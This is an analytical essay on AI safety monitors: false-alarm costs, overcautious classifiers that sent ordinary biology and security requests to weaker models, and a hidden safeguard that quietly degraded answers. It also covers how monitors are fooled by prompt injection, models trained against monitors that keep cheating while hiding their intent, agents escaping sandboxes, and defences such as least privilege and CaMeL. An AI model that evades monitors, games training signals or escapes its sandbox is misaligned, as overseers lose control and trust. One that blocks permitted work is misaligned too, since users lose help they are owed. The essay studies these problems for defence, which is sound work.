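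Axelsson worried mostly about the person who has to respond to the alarms. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. They suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device long before half of its alarms were false. He also cited security lore from 1948 that an intruder does best to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

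### The response sets the price

Most of auto mode's alarms don't need a human response, because the blocked action goes back to the agent. Anthropic says a false alarm therefore leads to a single retry. If a retry takes ten seconds, the 4,000 false alarms in the example add about 11 hours of delay across a million actions.

The same alarms would do much more harm if each one ended the agent's session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per checked action, and assuming the errors are independent, about 55% of harmless sessions with 200 checked actions would fail because of a false alarm.

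If a reviewer spent an hour on each alarm, finding the 83 harmful actions in the example would take about 4,083 hours, or two years of one person's work, which is 49 hours per harmful action.

False alarms harm chat users in other ways. When a question goes to a weaker model, the answer may be just as good if the question is simple, but nearly useless if it is hard. A refusal leaves the user with no answer. A user whose account is suspended also loses all later answers, along with any business that depends on the account.

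Responding to every alarm is worthwhile if

harm prevented per real alarm > cost per false alarm × (false alarms ÷ real alarms)

In the example, the ratio on the right is about 48. A retry easily meets this condition. Automatic suspension would be justified only if each correct suspension prevented at least as much harm as 48 wrongful ones cause. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, the ratio would be about 480.

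Acting on every signal from an intrusion detector is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals.

An AI company could similarly suspend accounts only after repeated alarms. Suppose one account in 10,000 is hostile and the monitor has the same error rates as before. If an account's first request sets off an alarm, the chance that the account is hostile is about 2%. If its second request does too, the chance rises to 81%, assuming false alarms on the same account are independent. In practice they aren't, because a security researcher asks about security every day and can set off false alarms repeatedly. The policy will therefore suspend harmless professionals as well as attackers.

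### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic faced this problem on a large scale with Claude Fable 5, which passed flagged requests on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In its June 9, 2026 launch announcement, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal.

The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that the 5% covers every handover, including the correct ones, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm. But it is also an average over all users, most of whom were probably not asking about viruses or software vulnerabilities. Handovers were normal for biologists, because Anthropic had set most biology and chemistry requests to go to Opus. Anthropic later said the model had launched with "almost all biology queries blocked".

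Complaints began at once. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, objected that a model marketed for scientific research could not explain what a prion is without a downgrade. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reproduces a Reddit post in which a user said that all their software security questions went to the older model. That is only one user's account, but even Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

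The caution was deliberate. Anthropic lets a request through only if it looks clearly safe, and calls this a safety margin. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so a small jailbreak may only give access to something inside the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous.

Biology has a further reason for a wide margin, since harmless and harmful work can look the same. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic says that the alternative to a very broad classifier was to delay the model by weeks or months. That argument is reasonable for users in other fields, who got a better model sooner, but biologists gained very little from the early release.

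Programmers soon got more false alarms too. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It brought Fable 5 back on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. If so, the classifier gave programmers more false alarms and added very little safety, although it probably helped to get the controls lifted.

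### What later versions changed

On August 7, Anthropic reported that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related handovers by about 85%. Most of the improvement was for clinical work and everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, so professional researchers, who had the most to lose from false alarms, benefited much less than other users.

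Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to Anthropic, its safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Anthropic defines false positives here as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". A harmless request that falls inside the safety margin therefore doesn't count as a false positive, because Anthropic meant to block it. The user gets the weaker model in either case, so operators comparing products should look at the share of all harmless requests that each one blocks.

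Anthropic also sells the same model with fewer safeguards to vetted customers, as Claude Mythos, so the loss in performance can be measured directly by comparing the two. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a programming blog, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although paddo says the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A handover can also reduce security. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the fallback model.

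The rate has continued to fall. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. If so, many of the earlier blocks came from an immature classifier and were not needed for safety.

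### Hidden and visible safeguards

The angriest reaction in June was to a safeguard that users could not see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card (a developer's safety report on a model) revealed the safeguard. Fable 5 would still answer requests about cutting-edge AI development, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers less useful without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

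Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's.

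There is a security argument for hiding when a safeguard triggers. If users can see each time it does, an attacker can learn by trial and error which requests trigger it. The operator then has to block a wider range of requests to keep the same protection, which causes more false alarms. A hidden safeguard reveals less to attackers, so it can be narrower.

But each false alarm from a hidden safeguard does more harm than one from a visible safeguard. Someone who sees a notice can rephrase the question or use another model, while someone who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may spend a week on bad advice, or give up a good idea because the model's version of it failed. The operator also loses a source of information, because users can't report false alarms they don't know about. The harm extends well beyond 0.03% of traffic, since any AI researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 had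 reason to wonder whether it was deliberate.

Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. A spokesperson told Fortune "We made the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to make the safeguard visible. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, as one would expect from the security argument.

Making the safeguard visible addressed Lambert's and Ball's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's about who gets to do AI research. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals.

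Even openly announced handovers can confuse users. paddo writes that when Fable 5 returned in July, many users were convinced that Anthropic had made the model worse. An outside benchmarking firm needed a day to establish that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Who gets the false alarms

A low average false-alarm rate can hide a high rate for a small group. For example, a classifier is likely to be less accurate in languages that make up little of its training data. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of a service's traffic is in English, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, and 5% is in another language, with a rate of 4.2%. The overall rate is 0.4%, the same as auto mode's, but people using the other language get 21 times as many false alarms per request as English users, and more than half of the total.

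Published averages don't show how false alarm rates differ between groups of users. Anthropic measured auto mode's 0.4% false alarm rate on its own employees' sessions, so it is weak evidence of the rate for a programmer in Hanoi who gives the agent instructions in Vietnamese. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two of their chat classifiers to flag 0.1% of conversations in the WildChat dataset. Such a target sets the average rate but doesn't limit the rate for any particular group, so an operator with users in several languages should measure each language separately.

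The difference is harder to correct than to find. Raising the threshold for the second language would let through more harmful requests in that language. Adding training examples in the language is a better remedy, but someone has to produce and check them.

Anthropic's main remedy for professionals is vetting. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* announces that security teams can also apply for advanced cybersecurity capabilities on cheaper models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5. This makes sense given the base rate. If vetting makes hostile users ten times rarer in a group, the share of alarms that are real falls from about 2% to 0.2%, and blocking on every alarm becomes much harder to justify. However, students and independent researchers without an organisation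 will probably find it harder to qualify, and they will keep getting false alarms.

### What a very low rate means at scale

Defenders of monitors can reply that the best systems rarely interrupt users. Cunningham and colleagues' newest chat classifier flagged one in 2,000 exchanges (0.05%) in a shadow deployment, where it scored production traffic without blocking any of it.

On a service that handles 100 million exchanges a day, a flag rate of 0.05% would produce 50,000 flags a day, or about 18 million a year. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful and the classifier caught all the harmful ones, 1,000 of each day's flags would be real and 49,000 would be false.

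Whether that is too many depends on what harm the classifier is meant to prevent. This one is meant to block help with weapons of mass destruction, and stopping one serious attempt to get that help is well worth losing 49 harmless answers. The same ratio would be hard to defend for a classifier that blocks rude jokes.

The low rate also depends on how narrow the subject is. If each exchange has a 0.05% chance of a flag, about 1% of 20-exchange sessions will have at least one. Fable 5's limit at launch was 5% of sessions, for classifiers that covered most of biology and chemistry and much of cybersecurity. Little ordinary conversation resembles a request for help with a nerve agent, but much ordinary programming involves looking for bugs, some of which are security holes.

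## Does a monitor remove failures or move them?

A sceptic can accept that monitors stop many of the harmful cases they check and still argue that the harm turns up elsewhere. It can move to places the monitor does not read. Attackers can target the monitor itself, and the system comes to depend on it. People may become less careful once the monitor is in place, and a model trained against it may learn only to look safe.

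All five things happen. They show that a monitor changes the attack surface, the set of places where a failure can start, but so does almost any new component. The claim that total expected harm did not fall is much stronger, and whether it is true depends on how often each of these things happens and how much damage it does.

### Harm moves to what the monitor does not read

In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, more than a third of the agent's changes were file edits that never reached auto mode's classifier. Anthropic concedes that its list of permission rules to suspend "will inevitably be incomplete", so some dangerous commands may skip the classifier too. Researchers have also paid less attention to some of the places where harm might move. In the review by Hossain and colleagues, 66% of the papers dealt with weaknesses in how agents take in information, and only 4.7% with weaknesses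 in what agents do, such as misusing a tool or escaping from a sandbox.

Harm can also move to another model. A user blocked by one company's classifier can try a competitor, or download a model and run it without a monitor. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes "LLMjacking", in which an intruder uses an organisation's stolen credentials to run AI models at its expense. The intruder can call the model directly and avoid any monitor the organisation runs, but not one run by the model's developer.

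This reduces the benefit of a monitor, but it cancels it only in an extreme case. If the harm is equally serious wherever it happens,

net harm prevented = harm stopped × (1 − d × s)

where d is the share of stopped attempts that somebody repeats elsewhere, and s is the share of those that succeed. Suppose a monitor stops 83 harmful requests, half of the users try another model, and 60% of those get what they want. About 25 requests succeed elsewhere and 58 do not. The gain disappears only if everyone tries again and everyone succeeds. The difficulty is that an operator can't observe what its users do on somebody else's model, so d is usually a guess.

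How much harm a monitor moves rather than removes also depends on the cause of the harm. When a monitor stops an agent from deleting the wrong branch by mistake, nobody will try to cause the same failure elsewhere. An attacker who plants instructions in customer emails may move on to another shop, so the monitor protects the first shop but perhaps doesn't reduce the harm to shops overall. Displacement is most worrying when a determined user wants help with a weapon, because they need only one model that will give it. That risk is a good reason to monitor more models rather than remove the monitor from this one.

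### The monitor becomes a target

An attacker who can influence the text a monitor reads can try to mislead the monitor as well as the agent. Testers have done this to both chat classifiers and agent monitors.

The damage an attacker can cause through a monitor depends on what the monitor can do. If it can only block, an attacker who fools it still faces the other layers, just as they would without the monitor. The attacker might also provoke it into blocking harmless work, delaying it. A monitor that can open files, run code or use passwords is riskier, because whoever controls it may gain those abilities.

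Designers can limit how much an attacker controls of what the monitor sees, as Anthropic does by withholding tool results from auto mode's monitor. If a planted file leads the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the monitor can still flag the action because the user did not ask for it. An injection therefore has to get past both the input scanner and a monitor that does not receive the planted text, which Anthropic calls "significantly harder than either alone". That is plausible, but the company gives no figure for the two layers together, and Rehberger's attack on auto mode shows that an injection can get past both.

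### The system depends on one more component

Security software often has wide access to the systems it protects, so a fault in it can be very expensive. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to Falcon, a CrowdStrike program that watches computers for signs of attack, crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the economic effects were broad because many of the affected machines belonged to large organisations.

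CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update, a file of settings describing suspicious behaviour. The definition behind the update listed 21 inputs, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier tests and updates had accepted any value for the last input, so the program never needed to read it. The July update required a specific value, and the program read past the end of its list. Because the program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the whole machine crashed. CrowdStrike's tool for checking such updates also assumed 21 inputs, so it approved the file.

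CrowdStrike now releases these updates to a small group first and then to wider ones, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. Operators of monitors should do the same, because they can change a written policy in minutes, and one badly worded sentence could block every refund in every shop that uses the monitor. Recovery would probably be easier than in 2024, because a monitor usually runs as a separate service. If it fails, the agent may stop, but the shop's computers keep working.

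A component of the AI stack, even one added for protection, can also give an attacker a way in. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that routes a company's traffic to many AI models and lets it manage keys, budgets and guardrails in one place. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions that searched computers for passwords and cloud credentials, and these were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the company believes the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software. Customers who ran the official packaged version were not affected, because it pinned its components to specific versions.

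In September, Shriki reported a flaw in the gateway's guardrail feature, which let administrators write their own guardrails as code. Anyone with administrator access could use the flaw to take full control of the server. That access was not always well protected, as 9.6% of 3,074 installations on the public internet either accepted the default master key or required no login. LiteLLM has fixed the flaw. The flaw that Shriki's team saw attackers exploit was a separate one in the gateway's login for tools.

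These cases are warnings about where a monitor runs and what it can access. A gateway holds the keys to every model a company uses and handles every prompt and answer, some of them confidential. A classifier that only scores text needs none of those keys. Many companies would run a gateway even without a monitor, for example to control spending. For them, only the risk added by the guardrail feature counts against monitoring.

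Brooker (2019), a software engineer, lists four conditions for redundancy to be worthwhile. The added complexity must not reduce availability more than the redundancy increases it. The system must also be able to run in a degraded mode, detect which components are healthy, and return to full redundancy afterwards. A degraded mode is especially useful for a monitor because it is better than failing open or failing closed for every action. If the furniture shop's monitor goes down, the agent could keep looking up orders and drafting replies while refunds and outgoing emails wait.

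### People and other layers relax

The best-known argument that redundancy can backfire comes from the political scientist Scott Sagan. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that the extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the three ways he thought this could happen.

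One is common-mode error, where a single fault disables everything. An extra aircraft engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures take the other engines with them. Suppose that each engine has a 10% chance of failing, a figure far too high for real engines but convenient here. With n engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is

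1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ

The last term is the chance that every engine fails without damaging the others, and the rest is the chance that at least one fails destructively. The total is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three, so the aircraft is less safe with three engines than with one. Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

Another mechanism is shirking, in which people do less because they expect somebody else to do the work. The last is overcompensation, in which people use the extra safety to take more risk. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened both a rubber seal in a booster joint and the backup seal behind it. Managers at the company that made the booster had supported a postponement, but changed their minds when an official reminded them of the backup. Other accounts of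 the decision put more weight on pressure to launch, or on NASA's habit of tolerating known problems.

LiteLLM's second malicious release, in October 2026, shows a safeguard being relaxed and then failing through a common cause. Releases normally needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in the office. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the company had loosened this rule the week of the attack to publish fixes more often, letting any two engineers trigger and approve a release. The attacker had stolen two engineers' access tokens, and used one to trigger the release and the other to approve it. Wang notes that the attacker also held the organisation owner's token and could have removed the rule anyway. The break-in had begun with a key that staff exposed by accident in May, marked for cancellation and never cancelled.

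Sagan's argument shows that these effects can happen, but not how often they do. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that nobody had public data on how strong they are, and that the result depends heavily on the assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, and a force of six is useless. Bunn instead assumed that each added guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, so it never reaches zero. If one guard's success is enough to stop an attack, the best force stops about 84% of attacks under Sagan's assumption and about 92% under Bunn's.

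*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated all three mechanisms on a computer and found support for two of them. In the simulation, common-mode errors made security fall as the force grew, and shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the system easily harmed by a common-mode error. Because the simulation starts from Sagan's hypotheses, it tests whether they are consistent with each other but cannot show how strong the mechanisms are in practice.

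The people who write permission rules and read logs might shirk if they know a monitor has been added, though the rules themselves do not become laxer. How much this matters depends on how careful those people were before. The testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands without any monitor to rely on, so adding one could not have made them much less careful. The effect could be much larger on a team that reads every command closely.

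### The model learns to look safe

Developers can use a monitor in training as well as in deployment, by rewarding the model for outputs that pass. The model can then earn the same reward by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways that the monitor misses.

OpenAI researchers tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They had a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs that it was cheating on programming tasks, and made the monitor's verdict part of the model's training reward. A little of this training improved behaviour. With too much, the model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed its intention to cheat in its reasoning.

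Dung and Mai cite a related 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately gave a model a bad behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a specific trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove it. This shows that hidden behaviour can survive training, but not that a monitor would create it.

A falling number of alarms can mislead a developer. In an invented example, a model cheats 100 times early in training. The monitor catches 90% of the 80 blatant cases and 20% of the 20 subtle ones, so it catches 76 and misses 24. Later the model cheats only 40 times, but 30 of the cases are subtle. At the same rates, the monitor catches 15 and misses 25. Alarms have fallen by about four fifths, but the number of missed cases has risen by one.

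The objection is therefore strong against training on a monitor's verdicts but much weaker against using a monitor only after deployment. A developer can keep the deployed monitor out of training so the model cannot adapt to it. Judging actions, as auto mode's monitor does, also helps because a model that has learned to hide its reasons still has to issue the command.

Some pressure of this kind remains within a single session, because auto mode lets a blocked agent try again. If the monitor had an independent 17% chance of missing each harmful attempt, an agent that tried three times would get at least one attempt past it 43% of the time. Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block, and the software ends the process if the agent reaches the limit on blocks when no user is available.

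### How much worse would the other layers have to get?

Suppose the other layers together miss 10% of harmful cases and a new monitor misses 17%, independently. The share that gets past everything falls from 10% to 0.10 × 0.17 = 1.7%. If people then relax, the other layers get worse, and the gain is gone when

new miss rate of the other layers × 0.17 = 0.10

which gives about 59%. The other layers would have to become almost six times as leaky before the monitor did no good. Carelessness on that scale is possible, but a sceptic who claims it should be able to point to it.

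Correlated errors make the margin much smaller. The next table uses the same two miss rates, and its last column assumes the monitor still misses the same share of whatever the other layers let through.

| Situation | Harmful cases that get past everything | Other layers' miss rate at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1.7% | 59% |
| Independent errors, monitor down 1% of the time and failing open | 1.8% | 56% |
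| Error correlation of 0.3 | 5.1% | 20% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the other layers need only let through twice as many failures. Random outages hardly change the result, but an attacker who can cause an outage or wait for one faces no monitor while it lasts.

The calculation also assumes that the amount at stake stays the same. If the furniture shop lets its agent handle three times as many refunds and doubles the maximum amount, it has six times as much to lose. Six times 1.7% is 10.2%, so the shop is back where it started even though no layer has got worse. This overcompensation seems a more realistic danger than a sixfold decline in the other layers, because a manager can make these changes in an afternoon and will probably have good commercial reasons to do so.

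A full account includes the harm that comes through the monitor and the legitimate work it stops. To use invented figures, suppose the shop faces 100 harmful actions a year that would cost $2,000 each, and 200,000 harmless ones. The monitor mistakenly stops 0.4% of the harmless actions and delays another 1% by failing closed during outages. Each mistaken stop or delay costs $2. There is also a 1% chance each year that an attacker gets in through the monitor and does $300,000 of damage.

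| Yearly cost | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.3 and doubled limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without the monitor | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Harm with the monitor | $3,400 | $10,200 | $20,300 |
| False alarms and outages | $5,600 | $5,600 | $5,600 |
| Expected harm through the monitor | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Net gain | $8,000 | $1,200 | −$8,900 |

In the last column, doubling the limits also doubles the cost of each harmful action that gets through. The owner might still be pleased, since higher limits save staff time, but the shop has used its monitor to work faster and is no safer. Outages also cost this shop more than false alarms ($4,000 versus $1,600), although vendors tend to advertise the false-alarm rate.

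When the monitor replaces a layer, the two miss rates no longer multiply. If a programmer who carefully reviewed each command missed 5% of failures, relying on the monitor instead raises the miss rate to 17%, more than three times as high.

In the experiments that compared auto mode with no checks, the agent had the same tasks in both conditions. They can show that a monitor prevents some harm when nothing else changes, but they can't show whether operators give a monitored agent riskier work. Bunn advised nuclear sites to decide how large an attack their defences must withstand, then stage mock attacks designed by people independent of the guards. An operator could test its whole system this way before installing the monitor and again some months afterwards, when staff are used to it. Between the two tests, the operator should record what the agent is allowed to do, how much money it can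 move, and how many hours people spend checking its work.

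## Would hard limits do the job better?

Many security engineers would first limit what the furniture shop's agent can do, and use a monitor only to supplement those limits. A hard limit, such as a permission or a sandbox, holds whether or not any model recognises an attack. But somebody has to write it and keep it up to date, and for some harms nobody knows how to write one.

### One success is enough

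Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 and has argued against relying on detection ever since. In *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), he was "very confident" that more AI was the wrong remedy. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he called even 99% detection "a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

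If a monitor misses a share m of attacks and an attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With a 1% miss rate and independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent, which can help either side. An attacker who can buy the same product may practise in private and attack the target only once, while one who has to practise on the target leaves failed attempts for the operator to find.

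The argument is much weaker for accidents. An agent that deletes the wrong folder isn't looking for a way past the monitor, so stopping 99% of such mistakes would be a very good result. Willison treats accidents and injection as separate problems and worries more about injection. After Anthropic published its results for auto mode, he decided to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

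*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three abilities that are dangerous in combination: reading private data, reading text that a stranger may have written, and sending information out. The furniture shop's agent has all three. Removing any one of them would prevent an attacker from using the agent to steal data, even if the attacker completely fooled the model. Removing access to private data would not prevent a fraudulent refund, however, because the refund doesn't require any.

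### An easily confused deputy

David C makes a similar argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it completely because databases can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no boundary between instructions and data, so David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

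The article describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its special authority to do what they lack the authority to do themselves. Designers should assume this will happen and constrain the system with safeguards that are not language models. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

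David C also cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer of the furniture shop cannot issue refunds or read other people's orders, so under this rule the agent could not do either while handling that customer's email. Staff or ordinary software would have to issue any refund in a separate step.

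This advice still includes monitoring. Attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls can give the operator an early warning.

### Least privilege and sandboxes

The rule about customers is a strict form of least privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines least privilege as limiting an agent to the minimum it needs for its current task, and adjusting the limit as the task changes. At the furniture shop, ordinary software could give the agent a key to one customer's orders when a case opens, and cancel the key when the case closes. A checkpoint would compare each of the agent's requests for a record with the key, and refuse any that the key didn't cover.

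*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, advises treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. This works only if every request passes through a checkpoint that the model cannot tamper with.

A sandbox applies the same idea to a whole working environment. The operating system lets the agent use only certain files and network addresses, so an attacker who takes over the agent can reach only those. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wrote that he trusts such a sandbox "a whole lot more" than a monitor.

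Sandboxes can fail too. During internal evaluations at OpenAI in 2026, agents in separate sandboxes got past their network restrictions through a shared service for fetching software packages. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to incomplete checking, because the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. That diagnosis is fair, but the incident also shows how hard it is to find every indirect route in advance. Willison (2026) quotes Matthew Green, who points out that people's personal agents will share email, chat and documents, much as these agents shared the package service.

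Hard limits have one advantage over any monitor. If an operator narrows the set of permitted actions and changes nothing else, everything the old rules blocked stays blocked. Changing a monitor doesn't guarantee this. When Anthropic strengthened auto mode's monitor, the new version missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught.

### Access control on each document

Companies often let an assistant search a store of documents and copy relevant passages into its prompt. If the search ignores who is asking, the assistant may receive passages that the user has no right to read. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the example of an insurance officer who may see one claim in her own queue but not the next one in the files. They compare three ways to enforce this:

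- The store keeps access details with every passage and filters on them during the search. Most stores support this, but a change of policy means updating a great many passages.
- The operator keeps a separate collection for each group of users. This gives the strongest isolation, at the price of duplicated documents and searches that cannot cross the boundary.
- The search returns everything, and a later filter removes what the user may not see. This is the easiest to build and the weakest, because if the filter fails, the text reaches the model.

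The first two keep forbidden text out of the model's prompt altogether, so no jailbreak or injection can make the model reveal it.

### Separating the planner from the reader

An agent that handles email has to read what strangers write, so least privilege alone does not fully protect it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues propose in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". They regard filters and monitors as useful obstacles that cannot guarantee this. They accept that an agent restricted in this way can no longer take on arbitrary tasks.

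In 2023, Willison proposed one way to impose a hard limit. A privileged model talks to the user and plans the work but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so it can't act on a planted instruction even if one takes it over.

The split has a gap. The CaMeL paper gives the example of a request to send Bob a document when his address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. Someone who has tampered with the notes can make the model return a different address, and the system then sends the document there, even though the privileged model's plan was correct.

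CaMeL, which comes from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, closes the gap by keeping track of where each piece of data came from:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and turns it into a short program: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it reaches an extraction step, it passes the notes to the quarantined model.
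3. The software stores the answer with a tag that records its source. The privileged model never sees the answer.
4. Before sending, the software checks the tag against a policy. The address came from notes that other people can edit, so unless it is already on a trusted list, the software asks the user.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as ordinary Python functions that run at each tool call. They could stop the furniture shop's email to a stranger, which a simple permission rule could not. A rule that also checks the tag can allow an email to an address from the order record and hold an email to an address from the body of a message.

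*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses both designs mathematically. In its model, the plain split stops an injection from adding tool calls but lets private text leak through a value the plan uses. Tags stop that leak no matter how the quarantined model behaves, with some exceptions. For example, an outsider who can see the details of refused requests may still learn something from them. Tags that follow only data also miss cases where private information determines which step the program takes next. The analysis does not cover CaMeL's strict mode, which is designed for those cases.

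### What the split costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with hidden attacks, with a comparatively modest loss of utility. Those tasks suit CaMeL because the tools have clear meanings and a plan needs only about five tool calls.

The burden is much greater for agents that click and type on a screen as a person would. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to such agents. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to write instructions in advance for every situation it can foresee, and the average plan grew to 41 tool calls.

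The researchers report that this kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That means the protected agent completed 62 of 109 tasks in at least one of five attempts. The 109 are apparently the tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the split. On a single attempt, the protected agent completed 31, or 28%. The unprotected agent would probably have failed some of the 109 on a second run, so 28% somewhat exaggerates the loss.

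Security is also weaker when an agent works through a screen. Software can write a policy for "send email", but a click has no fixed meaning and might open a menu or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues left such policies out. Text on the screen could not add steps to the agent's plan, but attackers could still mislead the model that read the screen and steer the agent towards a harmful choice among the planned steps. The researchers tried two extra checks, but neither reliably stopped this.

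### An illustration with assumed rates

Darapaneni and colleagues calculate how different layers would combine to protect an assistant for insurance officers. They chose every detection rate themselves and assumed that the layers fail independently, so the table contains no measurements. Each column adds one layer to those on its left, and each figure is the share of cases that still succeed.

| Type of failure | Model alone | Input filter | Output filter | Document access control | Quarantine |
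|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection, typed by the user | 40% | 12% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Indirect injection, hidden in a document | 80% | 76% | 42% | 42% | 4.2% |
| Unauthorised retrieval | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Invented answers | 30% | 30% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

If the model refuses 60% of direct injection attempts, the input filter stops 70% of the rest and the output filter stops half of what remains, 6% of attempts succeed (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). The input filter hardly affects indirect injection because it reads only the officer's question, not the documents the search retrieves later. An input check that also scanned those documents, as Claude Code's does, should stop more indirect injections.

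The 4.2% figure depends on the guess that quarantine stops 90% of indirect injections. If the output filter stopped 90% instead, it would cut them to 7.6% without quarantine. The row on unauthorised retrieval is more convincing because it depends less on guesswork. A claim file reads the same whether or not the officer is allowed to see it, so no classifier that judges only the text can distinguish the two cases.

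The calculation also makes hard limits look better than they are. In it, the input and output filters wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests, while access control and quarantine block none. But Foerster and colleagues' results suggest that a real quarantine can prevent a lot of legitimate work.

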